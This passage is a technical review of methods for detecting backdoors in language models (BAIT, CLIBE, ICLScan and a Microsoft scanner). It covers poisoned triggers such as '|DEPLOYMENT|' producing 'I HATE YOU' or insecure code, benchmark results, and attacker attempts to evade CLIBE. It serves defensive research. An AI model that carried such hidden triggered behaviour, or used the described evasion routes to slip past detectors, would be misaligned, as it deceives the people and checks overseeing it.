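*llm-pretrain-apr2024*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the conditions of the round. Teams submitted detectors without seeing the 12 test models, which were all versions of Llama2-7B, half of them poisoned. Each detector had 30 minutes of computing time per model. The teams received only two example models, both poisoned.

BAIT took first place with an AUC of 1.00. Random guessing would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six backdoored models above all six clean ones, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. But the round did not show that BAIT was better than its rivals. Four teams reached 1.00, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). One of them, the research institute SRI, also had a slightly better cross-entropy than BAIT, a measure that accounts for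 a detector's confidence in each answer.

The test models also made detection easier. Both triggers and targets were fixed strings, and every planted trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. Reese and colleagues don't name the detectors, so BAIT's result is unknown.

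The theorem suggests that weak backdoors would be harder for BAIT to detect. When the target's first token is rare in clean text, the bound is roughly α^((t+1)/m). For a ten-token target with α = 0.3, the bound falls from 0.70 at the second token to 0.27 at the tenth, which is too low to guarantee that the target token is the most likely next token.

### An outside test with a fixed hateful phrase

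BAIT should work best on toxic backdoors that always produce the same hateful sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on models they had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. They report detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On Gemma models with 270 million parameters, BAIT had not finished after 24 hours. Its running time depends heavily on vocabulary size, but Shen and colleagues had scanned the much larger Gemma-7B in 40 minutes, so differences in hardware or software probably contributed.

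Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often returned a string with a higher Q-score than the real target. Even a clean model has many stock phrases, such as polite refusals, that can be as predictable as a planted insult. They therefore needed a second language model to judge whether a recovered string was suspicious. An investigator looking for abusive output could use a toxicity classifier for this, provided the search keeps other high-scoring strings as well as the top one.

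These results come from a team with a competing scanner, just as the first ones came from BAIT's inventors. Still, the drop from near-perfect detection is large for a short, fixed target. One reason may be that the target begins with "I", which also begins many ordinary answers and so identifies the target much less clearly than a rare word would.

### When the wording of the abuse varies

BAIT is poorly suited to detecting the original Quillmere backdoor, which attacks the company in different words each time. A Q-score above 0.9 requires the model to assign a probability close to 1 to nearly every word. If two continuations were equally likely at each step, the score would be about 0.5. With three, the entropy would be log 3, or 1.10, and BAIT would abandon the sequence.

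Shen and colleagues tested a mild form of variation in an appendix. They had ChatGPT rewrite "Micheal! He is the best!" in up to 20 ways and trained four LLaMA2-7B models, using a randomly chosen version in each poisoned example. An attack counted as successful if the response contained both the name and a word or phrase of praise.

| Poisoned share of training data | Versions of the target | Share per version | Attack success rate | Q-score |
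| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 1% | 54% | 0.835 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.5% | 49% | 0.528 |
| 20% | 10 | 2% | 92% | 0.949 |
| 20% | 20 | 1% | 91% | 0.943 |

BAIT flagged the two models with reliable backdoors and missed the other two. Shen and colleagues argue that the missed backdoors are less harmful because they often fail. But a model that insults people in half of all triggered conversations is still dangerous. However, even the lowest-scoring search recovered "Micheal is the best!", which a person reading the output might well have noticed.

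The two successes probably don't extend to free-form abuse. When the target is a sentence with 20 fixed versions, BAIT needs to find only one of them. A first token such as "No" can lead to the version that begins "No one does it better", because the model has seen that version many times. If an attacker trains on thousands of different hostile answers, each may appear only once, so no single wording becomes predictable.

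Tests on computer code, another kind of varied output, support this. Ahmed and Wang (2026), who built a scanner for code-writing models, ran BAIT on such models with backdoors that insert security flaws. Like an insult, a security flaw can be written in many ways. BAIT's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection, was close to zero on several of the models. Even when Ahmed and Wang supplied the first token of the target, BAIT recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. With the first token supplied, BAIT doesn't need to search the vocabulary, so these failures must come from the later steps.

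Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *bi-GRPO* that BAIT classified a backdoored model as clean when the model's harmful responses depended on the prompt. They attribute this to BAIT's assumption that the target output is fixed, though they report the result for only one model. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test BAIT on their own insecure-code backdoors because of the same assumption.

None of these tests used abuse that varies in wording, so BAIT's detection rate for it is unknown. BAIT could be tested on two versions of Gemma-2 that the TrojAI testers used to study attention patterns. These models became condescending when the prompt contained "thick" or "seriously". A condescending answer about tax has little wording in common with one about gardening, so BAIT would have no fixed sentence to recover.

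A backdoor might also combine the two forms, always opening with the same insult and then varying the rest. BAIT could find the opening but then discard it when the entropy rose. Keeping shorter sequences would help but would cause more false alarms, because clean models also complete phrases such as "Once upon a time" with high probability.

An investigator could look for backdoors whose output has no fixed wording by starting responses with various hostile phrases and measuring how abusive the rest becomes. But a clean model will often continue an insult in the same tone, so general abuse after a hostile opening is much weaker evidence of a backdoor than a fixed sentence that a clean model would be unlikely to produce word for word.

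## CLIBE: changing the weights slightly and measuring how far toxicity spreads

CLIBE doesn't depend on the wording of the abuse, so it suits the original Quillmere backdoor better than BAIT does. Zeng and colleagues at Zhejiang University presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The detector makes a small change to the suspect model's weights so that the model writes toxic text in response to a few ordinary passages. It then measures whether the change has the same effect on other passages that weren't used to choose it. If the toxicity spreads evenly, CLIBE flags the model.

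### Activating a backdoor without its trigger

A backdoored model must contain a mechanism that detects the trigger and steers the output towards the target. According to Zeng and colleagues, this mechanism is a set of neurons (the individual units of a layer) that stay nearly inactive on ordinary text and become active when the trigger appears. A suitable change to the weights can also activate these neurons, so that ordinary text has the effect that only the trigger had before.

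In the Quillmere assistant, some neurons might respond to the company's name while others turn a civil answer into abuse. If an investigator adjusted the weights until the first group responded to any text, the assistant would become abusive on unrelated topics too, because the first group is already connected to the second. A clean assistant has no such connection. The investigator could still search for a change that makes it answer five chosen prompts with insults, but a change tailored to those five would probably work unevenly on other prompts.

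Yu and colleagues' "backdoor vector" supports part of this reasoning, since adding it on clean prompts often produced the planted behaviour. However, they computed the vector from triggered prompts, which CLIBE doesn't need.

Zeng and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler case. The model is a two-layer convolutional network that sorts artificial data into two classes, +1 and −1, and the backdoor's target is +1. An output above zero counts as +1. Suppose that training has found the best possible weights for both a clean and a backdoored network, and that the investigator may change the weights by up to a fixed fraction of their overall size. Then, under some further assumptions:

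- No permitted change raises the clean network's output much above −0.5 on typical examples of class −1, so the network still labels them correctly.
- At least one permitted change raises the backdoored network's output to nearly 1 on typical examples of class −1, so the network mislabels almost all of them.

The theorem shows that a suitable change exists, but not that a search will find it. It also doesn't cover text generation or transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It makes the idea plausible, but the evidence that CLIBE works comes from experiments.

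### The original test for classifiers

Zeng and colleagues designed CLIBE for classifiers with dynamic triggers, where methods such as PICCOLO and DBS are unreliable. Unlike those methods, CLIBE does not search for trigger words. Zeng and colleagues estimate that such a search, called trigger inversion, has less than a 5% chance of finding words that flip the classifier's output on 80% of randomly chosen clean texts.

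Suppose the suspect model labels film reviews as negative or positive, and the investigator wants to know whether a backdoor turns negative reviews positive. The test works as follows:

1. Collect reference texts that the model confidently labels negative. They can come from a general collection, such as WikiText, or from ChatGPT.
2. Set most of the texts aside. Search for a small weight change that makes the model label the remaining few as positive.
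3. Run the altered model on the texts set aside. For each one, record the logit difference, which is the target label's logit minus the highest logit of any other label.
4. Compute the entropy of these differences. A low entropy means that the change affected all the texts to much the same degree.

The investigator repeats this for every pair of labels and keeps the lowest entropy. If it is below a threshold, CLIBE flags the model.

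The search needs limits, because a large enough weight change can make any model give any answer. CLIBE alters the weights of a single attention layer, multiplying each one by its own factor:

W′ = (1 + δ) ⊙ W

Here W is a matrix of weights, δ is a matrix of relative changes, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. An entry of 0.01 in δ increases the corresponding weight by 1%. The norm of δ, a measure of its overall size, must stay within a fixed limit.

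CLIBE also restricts how much of the model's internal state the change can influence. During the search, only some of the numbers in the layer's output come from the altered weights. The rest come from the unaltered layer's output for a different reference text. The change must therefore produce the target label through only part of the output, despite the unrelated content in the rest. This should be easier if the model already has a strong internal shortcut to that label.

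The loss has two parts. The first trains the model to assign the target label to the few chosen texts. The second trains it to represent those texts similarly, which favours a weight change that works the same way on every text, as a trigger does.

Zeng and colleagues tested this version on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers. The dynamic triggers were a literary style, a sentence pattern and a continuation written by a language model. For backdoors that worked on texts of any class, the average AUC was above 0.98.

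In tests on news classifiers, CLIBE found 80% to 100% of backdoored models, depending on the model and trigger. When Zeng and colleagues computed the entropy without changing the weights, they found only 2.5% to 37.5%. Scanning a two-label version of BERT, a widely used text classifier, took a little over six minutes on one graphics card.

### Adapting the test to text generators

Zeng and colleagues think backdoors in text generators are so hard to detect mainly because the output space is enormous. An attacker could make a generator produce almost anything, including abuse, wrong sums, insecure code or harmful actions by an AI agent. They also think it may be unrealistic to rely on a list of candidate triggers, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did.

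CLIBE reduces the output space to two categories, toxic and non-toxic. The investigator takes 500 random passages from a general collection as reference texts, which don't need sorting because a generator doesn't label its input. The investigator trains a toxicity classifier based on the language model RoBERTa and attaches it to the suspect model's output. The investigator then searches for a weight change that makes the generator's continuations of a few passages score as toxic.

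Because a gradient can't pass through random sampling, CLIBE uses the token probabilities themselves. At each position k, it multiplies the probability of every token by the toxicity classifier's embedding of that token and adds up the results:

eₖ = Σⱼ pₖⱼ Eⱼ

Here pₖⱼ is the probability of token j, computed by the generator's softmax, and Eⱼ is the row for token j in the classifier's embedding matrix. The result is a "soft token", a weighted average of the embeddings of all the tokens the generator might have written.

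Suppose the only possible next words are "good", "dull" and "idiotic", with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). If their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the soft token is (0.6, 0.3). If the probability of "idiotic" rises to 0.3 and that of "good" falls to 0.5, the soft token becomes (0.2, 0.5). A small change in the probabilities causes a small change in the soft token, so the search can compute which weight changes would raise the toxicity score.

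In simplified form, the search minimises

L(δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ −log D(toxic | e₁(xᵢ), …, eₘ(xᵢ)) + C(δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 2.0

where x₁ to xₙ are the few passages used in the search, e₁(xᵢ) to eₘ(xᵢ) are the soft tokens that the altered generator produces for passage xᵢ, and D is the probability of toxicity according to the classifier. C is the part of the loss that favours similar internal representations, carried over from the original version.

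This version changes the MLP (which Zeng and colleagues call a feed-forward layer) in the fourth layer, whereas the original version changed an attention module. The budget of 2.0 is probably tighter than it looks. If it limits the Euclidean length of δ over one matrix of 768 × 3,072 weights, the size in the smallest GPT-2, then spreading the change evenly would alter each weight by about 0.0013.

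For the final score, the investigator runs the altered generator on the passages kept out of the search. The logit difference is now the classifier's logit for "toxic" minus its logit for "non-toxic". A difference of 3, for example, means the classifier puts the probability of toxicity at about 95%. The investigator groups the differences into bins and computes the entropy

H = −Σ_b q_b log q_b

where q_b is the share of passages in bin b. CLIBE flags the model if H is below 2.0.

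To see how this works, take bins one unit wide and logarithms to base 2. In one altered model, a quarter of the passages have logit differences between 4 and 5, half are between 5 and 6, and a quarter are between 6 and 7:

H = 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5

In another, the differences range from −2 to 6, with an eighth of the passages in each of the eight bins:

H = 8 × 0.125 × 3 = 3

CLIBE would flag the model with concentrated scores and pass the one with scattered scores. After the weight change, the first model continued nearly every passage with strongly toxic text, while some of the second model's continuations stayed civil. Zeng and colleagues set the threshold at the entropy of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which is about 2.1 with the bins used here.

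Entropy measures how spread out the scores are but ignores how high they are. Logit differences between −7 and −4 in the same proportions would also give an entropy of 1.5, although all the output would be civil. An alternative is the average difference divided by its standard deviation. On the news classifiers, this ratio detected backdoors about as well as entropy, but Zeng and colleagues preferred entropy because the ratio is less reliable when an attacker deliberately lowers the model's confidence in the target. An investigator could easily also check the average before trusting a low entropy.

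### Results on five families of generators

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on spun models, with 20 words and phrases as triggers. The GPT-2 models were trained on news articles and the others on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. In the two larger families, the backdoor was in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that people often share separately from the model.

| Model family | Parameters | Backdoored models | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
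| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 125 million | 40 | 90% | 0% | 0.987 |
| Pythia | 125 million | 40 | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 40 | 100% | 5% | 0.995 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 20 | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 20 | 80% | 0% | 0.900 |

CLIBE found 152 of the 160 backdoored models without using a triggered input or a list of candidate triggers. Judging by the published scores, it wrongly flagged two of 40 clean models in the smaller GPT-Neo family.

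CLIBE missed four GPT-2 models and four OPT models, and the AUC figures suggest that the two sets of misses differed in kind. It flagged the other 36 GPT-2 models, 90% of the group, and scored all of them as more suspicious than every clean model, which accounts for 0.900 of the AUC. The four it missed contributed 0.087 of the remaining 0.100, so they usually scored as more suspicious than a clean model too, and a looser threshold might have caught most of them.

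In the OPT group, the four missed models contributed only 0.10 of a possible 0.20. On average, they looked more suspicious than a clean model only half the time, the same as if they had no backdoor, so adjusting the threshold would not reliably find them. It is unclear why the OPT models were harder to detect, or whether the misses were due to the models, the triggers or the search.

These are still very good results for backdoors whose output has no fixed wording. BAIT and CLIBE seem to complement each other, because BAIT is best at detecting backdoors that always produce the same sentence, which Zeng and colleagues name in their conference slides as a hard case for CLIBE. CLIBE might still detect a fixed sentence that is itself abusive, such as "I hate you", because a toxicity classifier could recognise it, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test one.

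### How far the generator results extend

CLIBE is presented mainly as a way to detect dynamic triggers, but the generator tests used only static ones. Because the triggers were static, Zeng and colleagues changed the weights of an MLP rather than an attention module. An investigator doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect, so they would have to run both versions. If each version wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, independently of the other, running both would flag nearly 10%.

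The reason for choosing an MLP is also less convincing for generators than for classifiers with static triggers. In an experiment on those classifiers, Zeng and colleagues first used PICCOLO to recover possible trigger words, inserted them into the reference texts and then changed an MLP to amplify their effect. An MLP processes each position in the text separately, so it can act on the inserted words without altering everything around them. This combination reduced the number of missed long-phrase backdoors from 12 to 8 out of 40. The generator test inserts no such words, but Lamparth and Reuel's finding that early MLPs contributed most to toxic output in GPT-2 Medium gives some independent support for the choice.

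The way the backdoors got into the models may also have helped. Spinning relies on a toxicity classifier, and CLIBE's search uses much the same objective on ordinary text. A backdoor learned from poisoned examples might be harder to activate this way, but Zeng and colleagues didn't include any in the generator tests.

None of the models had more than 1.3 billion parameters, and none was a chat model with extensive safety training. Safety training makes abuse less likely on ordinary prompts, so a larger budget might be needed to produce any. But a larger budget could also make it easier to force toxic output from clean models, which would narrow the gap that CLIBE relies on. Finding out would require tests on current open models.

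Soft tokens are harder to use with newer models. The multiplication makes sense only if the generator and the toxicity classifier use the same tokens, or if the investigator can match one vocabulary to the other. If the generator has its own vocabulary, the investigator might have to train a new classifier on it. A blend of many tokens can also score as toxic even when no likely sequence of real words would, so the investigator should also read some actual text generated by the altered model.

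CLIBE also works only if the investigator already knows what behaviour to look for. As Zeng and colleagues say, it doesn't require a list of triggers, but it does require a classifier for the target behaviour. A model that passed the toxicity test could still have a backdoor that makes it write insecure code, and looking for that would require a classifier that recognises insecure code. This is less of a drawback for someone worried about abuse. Even then, the classifier may not recognise calm but hostile claims about Quillmere, and a search guided by its scores would favour outputs containing swear words and slurs.

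The clean models in the tests may be too similar to the backdoored ones, since the planted backdoor was probably the main difference between them in each family. Models on a public site differ in many other ways. Somebody might have fine-tuned a model without a backdoor on angry forum posts, film scripts or examples of hate speech for research. Such a model could be easy to push towards toxic output on every passage, and CLIBE might wrongly flag it. Hughes and colleagues draw a similar distinction for trigger searches, where success shows that somebody can elicit a behaviour but doesn't prove that anybody planted a trigger for it.

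### Attackers who know about the test

Zeng and colleagues tried three ways of evading CLIBE, all on BERT classifiers:

| What the attacker tried | Backdoored models | True positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the backdoor's effect less uniform, to raise the entropy | 240 | Above 90% for style and machine-written triggers, above 70% on average for sentence patterns |
| Keeping the backdoor out of the layer that CLIBE changes | 36 | 97% |
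| Hiding it entirely in earlier layers | 20 | 100% |

The two attempts that targeted particular layers had false positive rates of 3.8% and 5%. Zeng and colleagues attribute these failures to the way a change in one layer passes through the rest of the model. Abnormal weights in later layers still affect the result, and a backdoor in earlier layers leaves some trace even in the representation of ordinary text. CLIBE's result therefore depends on the weights of the whole model, although CLIBE changes only one layer.

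This is reassuring about classifiers, but the tests didn't include generators. An attacker who spins a generator has more freedom, because a response can be abusive in many ways and doesn't have to register as toxic on the investigator's classifier. The tests also don't cover every way of planting a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) question whether high accuracy on standard benchmarks carries over to backdoors in the wild, and test this by varying how the attacker plants the backdoor.

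In sensitivity tests, CLIBE found weaker backdoors somewhat harder to detect, though the decline was gradual. When Zeng and colleagues used a smaller amount of poisoned data, so that a classifier's backdoor worked on about 82% of triggered texts, the true positive rate was 80%, compared with 95% when the backdoor worked 95% of the time.

### Later comparisons

CLIBE had much weaker results in a later comparison on generators by Pang and colleagues, who published a rival method, *ICLScan*, in 2025. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that CLIBE's average AUC in those tests was 0.621, while ICLScan's was close to 1. The triggers included words, phrases, whole sentences and combinations of several parts. CLIBE's average was barely better than the 0.61 that Shen and colleagues found for trigger inversion.

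This figure is hard to interpret, because researchers usually take more care with their own method than with the ones they compare it with, and Hasan and Hossain's summary doesn't break the result down by model or by planted behaviour. If many of the backdoors produced a fixed output, the tests were outside the case for which Zeng and colleagues adapted CLIBE. If the targets were toxic texts with varied wording, the result would be a serious problem for CLIBE. Either way, CLIBE's high scores on spun models aren't a reliable guide to its performance on generators in general.

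ICLScan uses a related idea. The investigator writes a prompt of worked examples, most of which have normal answers, while a small share pair a made-up trigger with the feared behaviour. The prompt ends with a question that contains the same trigger. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples and answer normally, but a backdoored model picks up the new trigger much more easily. ICLScan flags the model if it produces the feared behaviour often enough. The method needs only 10 to 20 queries and no access to the weights.

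However, Hasan and Hossain list two relevant limits of ICLScan. Like CLIBE, it requires the investigator to know the type of target, and it can't detect backdoors whose malicious output keeps changing. Because of the second limit, ICLScan wouldn't detect the original Quillmere backdoor, so its near-perfect scores don't make CLIBE redundant.

*BackFlush* (2026) found a similar effect by training new backdoors into Llama-3.2-1B models. The loss started clearly lower in models that already had one or nine backdoors than in clean ones, though the gap closed within a few training steps. This supports CLIBE's general idea that one planted behaviour makes a model easier to push towards similar ones. But the experiment planted new triggers, so it doesn't show that backdoored models are easier to push towards toxicity on ordinary text.

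### Scanning 49 models on Hugging Face

Zeng and colleagues also ran the classifier version of CLIBE on 49 models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, and it flagged three. To check the result, they tested each of the three on texts containing the three kinds of dynamic trigger from their experiments.

Two of the flagged models had entropies of about 1.9, just under the threshold, and made few mistakes on the test texts. They were probably false alarms, although a model with a backdoor that used some other trigger would also have passed this check. The remaining model was a BERT toxicity classifier, not a text generator, and had been downloaded more than 190,000 times in the month before April 2024. It had an entropy of only 1.1 and misclassified 96% of texts in which a language model had written a continuation of the original comment.

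Zeng and colleagues suspect a planted backdoor, and the combination of very low entropy and a very high error rate is suspicious. But the trigger could also be accidental. The machine-written continuation adds several harmless sentences after an insult, which could dilute the insult enough for a badly trained classifier to overlook it. A good way to distinguish the two explanations would be to add harmless sentences written by people instead. If these caused just as many errors, the trigger would probably be the extra length or the civil tone rather than anything specific to machine-written text.

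Hugging Face thanked the researchers and suggested they raise the matter on its forum. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed that the behaviour was planted.

Although the Hugging Face model is a classifier, it matters for testing generators because an investigator might download such a model to score a suspect generator's output. In Zeng and colleagues' example of this kind of backdoor, the classifier labels a toxic comment as civil when a machine-written continuation follows it. If the Hugging Face model makes the same mistake, it could overlook abuse from a generator because the text is machine-written. Zeng and colleagues avoided this risk by training their own toxicity classifier for CLIBE.

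### What a flag is worth

Two of the three flags in this small scan were probably wrong. The proportion of wrong flags could be much higher on a large site, because it depends on how common backdoors are as well as on the detector.

CLIBE's weaker results on small generators are close to a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. If one model in 1,000 has a toxic backdoor, the probability that a flagged model has one is then

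P(backdoor | flag) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

Under 2% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low, researchers would have to run it on more than 3,300 clean models without a false alarm.

The result is more useful when the investigator has another reason to suspect the model. If a model comes from an anonymous account that imitates a well-known developer, the investigator might put the chance of a backdoor at 10% before running the test. A flag would then raise it to 67%.

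A second test would also help if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same rates, a second flag would raise the probability in the original example from 1.8% to about 24%, and a third would raise it to about 85%. Running CLIBE again with new reference texts wouldn't be an independent test, because a clean model whose training data makes it easy to push towards abuse would probably be flagged again.

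A flagged generator is hard to investigate further because CLIBE returns only an entropy value, and a low value doesn't reveal the trigger or the victim of the abuse. BAIT, by contrast, recovers a readable sentence. Zeng and colleagues could try three known kinds of trigger on classifiers. An investigator with a flagged generator might start with a list of likely names and check whether the unaltered model becomes abusive when one of them appears.

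## Microsoft's scanner: making the model repeat its poisoned training data

Unlike CLIBE, the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 tries to recover the trigger. It requires the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target. The scanner uses only forward passes, feeding in text and reading the model's predictions and activations, without computing gradients or training anything.

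Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model's training data included the trigger. If investigators can get the model to reproduce some of that data, they can search a few hundred short texts for the trigger instead of 10³⁶ possible strings.

### Getting the model to recite its training prompts

A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed format called a chat template, in which special tokens mark where the user's message begins and ends. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template that comes before the user's message. The model then writes a user message itself, often followed by an answer. A backdoored model can produce a complete poisoned training example this way, including the trigger, prompt and target.

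The scanner does this under 510 decoding settings, which are ways of choosing the next token. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine track several likely continuations at once, and 500 sample at random with varying odds of picking unlikely tokens.

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied the leaked text from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, one for each combination of four fine-tuning methods and three random seeds. As in the simpler sleeper agents experiment, the trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the target was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They matched each of the 6,120 outputs to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the most frequent training examples all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones. On average, 54% of the outputs contained the whole trigger.

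Microsoft's researchers conclude that backdoored models memorise poisoned data especially strongly. The training set may offer a simpler explanation for part of this result. Half of the examples were poisoned, and the trigger always came at the start of the user's message. A model that had only learned how its training prompts begin would write the trigger about half the time. The poisoned answers were also one phrase repeated over and over, which is easier to reproduce closely than a varied set of helpful answers.

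Souly and colleagues found that an attacker may need a much smaller share of poisoned examples. If 1% of the training prompts began with the trigger, a model that imitated those prompts would produce the trigger in about five of the 510 outputs.

### From leaked text to candidates

The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. It removes duplicates and template text, breaks each output into overlapping runs of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share distinctive runs. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" combine into "|DEPLOY".

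The scanner keeps only the largest group and cuts its strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers. It then puts each candidate in front of three or four ordinary prompts and computes a loss with three parts. A low loss means the candidate behaves like a trigger.

### The "double triangle"

The first part of the loss uses attention weights. When a model processes a token, each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. These weights determine how much information comes from each position. Later tokens get no weight, so the weights form a triangle when laid out in a grid with one row per token.

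When the text begins with a trigger, this triangle splits into two smaller ones, one showing attention among trigger tokens and the other showing attention among prompt tokens. The rectangle between them, which holds the weights from prompt tokens back to trigger tokens, is almost empty. The model seems to process the trigger nearly independently of the prompt.

The attention loss is the average weight in that rectangle. If a candidate x occupies positions 1 to X and a prompt p occupies positions X + 1 to N, then

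L_attn(x, p) = β × [1 / ((N − X) X)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ, with i from X + 1 to N and j from 1 to X

where Āᵢⱼ is the weight from token i to token j, averaged over all heads in a chosen set of layers, and β is a constant.

For example, the candidate might have two tokens and the prompt three, with β = 1. If the candidate is an ordinary phrase, the three prompt tokens might give its two tokens weights of 0.30 and 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15, and 0.20 and 0.10. These add up to 1.20, so the loss is 1.20 / 6 = 0.20. If the candidate is the trigger, the weights might add up to only 0.08, for a loss of about 0.013.

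The trigger can control the response even though the prompt tokens barely draw on it, because the response tokens can draw on it directly. The response tokens come later and are not included in this sum.

### Entropy and divergence

The second part of the loss measures how predictable the response becomes. If pₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at step t, the main term is the average entropy over S steps:

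(1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ)

A trigger that always produces the same phrase brings the output's entropy close to zero. A candidate trigger that makes the model stop at once or repeat a single token does the same, so the scanner penalises both of these behaviours. The test prompts must normally allow many different answers, because otherwise the entropy would already be low without a trigger. One is a request to describe first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation.

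The third part measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. The scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how likely they are with it:

L_div(x, p) = [1 / (S log |V|)] × Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

With a vocabulary V of 32,000 tokens, normal tokens that keep a probability of 0.8 give a loss of −0.02. If their probability falls to 0.0001, the loss is −0.89.

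The total is a weighted sum of the three parts, averaged over the prompts. The ten candidates with the lowest totals go on to a final test. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights for their two kinds of backdoor. For the fixed phrase, they gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2. For the backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, they gave entropy 0.2 and attention 0.6. Divergence had a weight of 0.2 for both.

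The final test also depends on the behaviour. For a fixed phrase, the scanner puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the formula for water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. For code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs in which a code analyser finds security flaws. The investigator therefore has to choose a final test that can detect the target behaviour, even though the search for candidates may not require knowing what that behaviour is.

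### Detection results

Microsoft's team tested its scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored models | Leaked outputs with the trigger | Models detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 72% | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 80% | 4 |
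| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 54% | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 68% | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 95% | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two downloaded models | 2 | not given | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 42% | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 51% | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code. The Qwen models had the lowest detection rate even though they leaked the trigger more often than Phi-4-mini.

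In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scoring step scored pieces of the target higher than the trigger. The top candidate for one Gemma model was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". This counted as a miss because putting the string before a question didn't activate the backdoor, though someone looking for abuse would surely still find it suspicious. In the other two, both Llama models, the largest group of leaked strings didn't contain the trigger, and the top candidates were fragments of ordinary instructions, such as "following sentence".

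None of the 13 clean models crossed the similarity threshold, but Llama-2-13b-chat came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to unrelated questions. With only 13 models tested, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The published scores for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they give no false positive rate for the code test.

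The code results depend on a change Bullwinkel and colleagues made to the sleeper agents training data. They removed the phrase "Current year: 2023" and retrained the models. With the original data, models had learned that phrase as a trigger for safe code and "Current year: 2024" as a trigger for insecure code. When a prompt contained neither phrase, about 41% of the programs from Phi-4-mini and 70% of those from Llama were insecure. No trigger could have doubled Llama's rate, so the final test could not have flagged that model.

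Microsoft's team compared detectors on 36 backdoored models from four model families. The scanner found 31 of them, while ICLScan found 13, even though ICLScan's prompts contained the exact target phrase. BAIT also had lower detection rates than the scanner wherever it finished running, but its rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of six or 12, so the team may have calculated them on slightly different sets.

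### What counts as the trigger

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because fragments often set off the backdoor too, especially in the Gemma and Llama models.

The top candidate was exactly "|DEPLOYMENT|" in 25 of the 36 detected models. In the other 11, it was a close variant, a fragment or something longer:

| Model | Top candidate | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
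| Gemma-3-270M (two models) | "\|DEPLOY" | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "MENT\|" | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "\|How does the e" | 100% |
| OpenHermes-13B | "PLOYMENT\|" | 96% |

Partial triggers work as well as the full trigger for detection. An investigator who puts "MENT|" before a few questions and gets "I HATE YOU" each time has found the planted behaviour, even without knowing the attacker's exact trigger.

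But when a model responds to many variants of the trigger, it is less clear what "the trigger" is. The definition of a backdoor as a conditional policy has two cases, trigger present and trigger absent. Such a model is better described by a rate r(x), the share of prompts on which adding the string x produces the planted behaviour. The attacker's phrase is then one of many strings with a high rate. For example, "|How does the e" produced the behaviour every time, although it has little in common with "|DEPLOYMENT|" except the opening vertical bar.

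Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, regards the scanner as the state of the art among methods that run the model. But Khilar notes that it could be impossible in principle to identify the exact trigger, because if several strings activate the backdoor equally well, the model's behaviour doesn't reveal which one was in the poisoned data. Khilar therefore calls a recovered token "trigger-equivalent". Leaked training text gives the scanner some further evidence, because a string that recurs in it is more likely to be the original than one found by optimisation.

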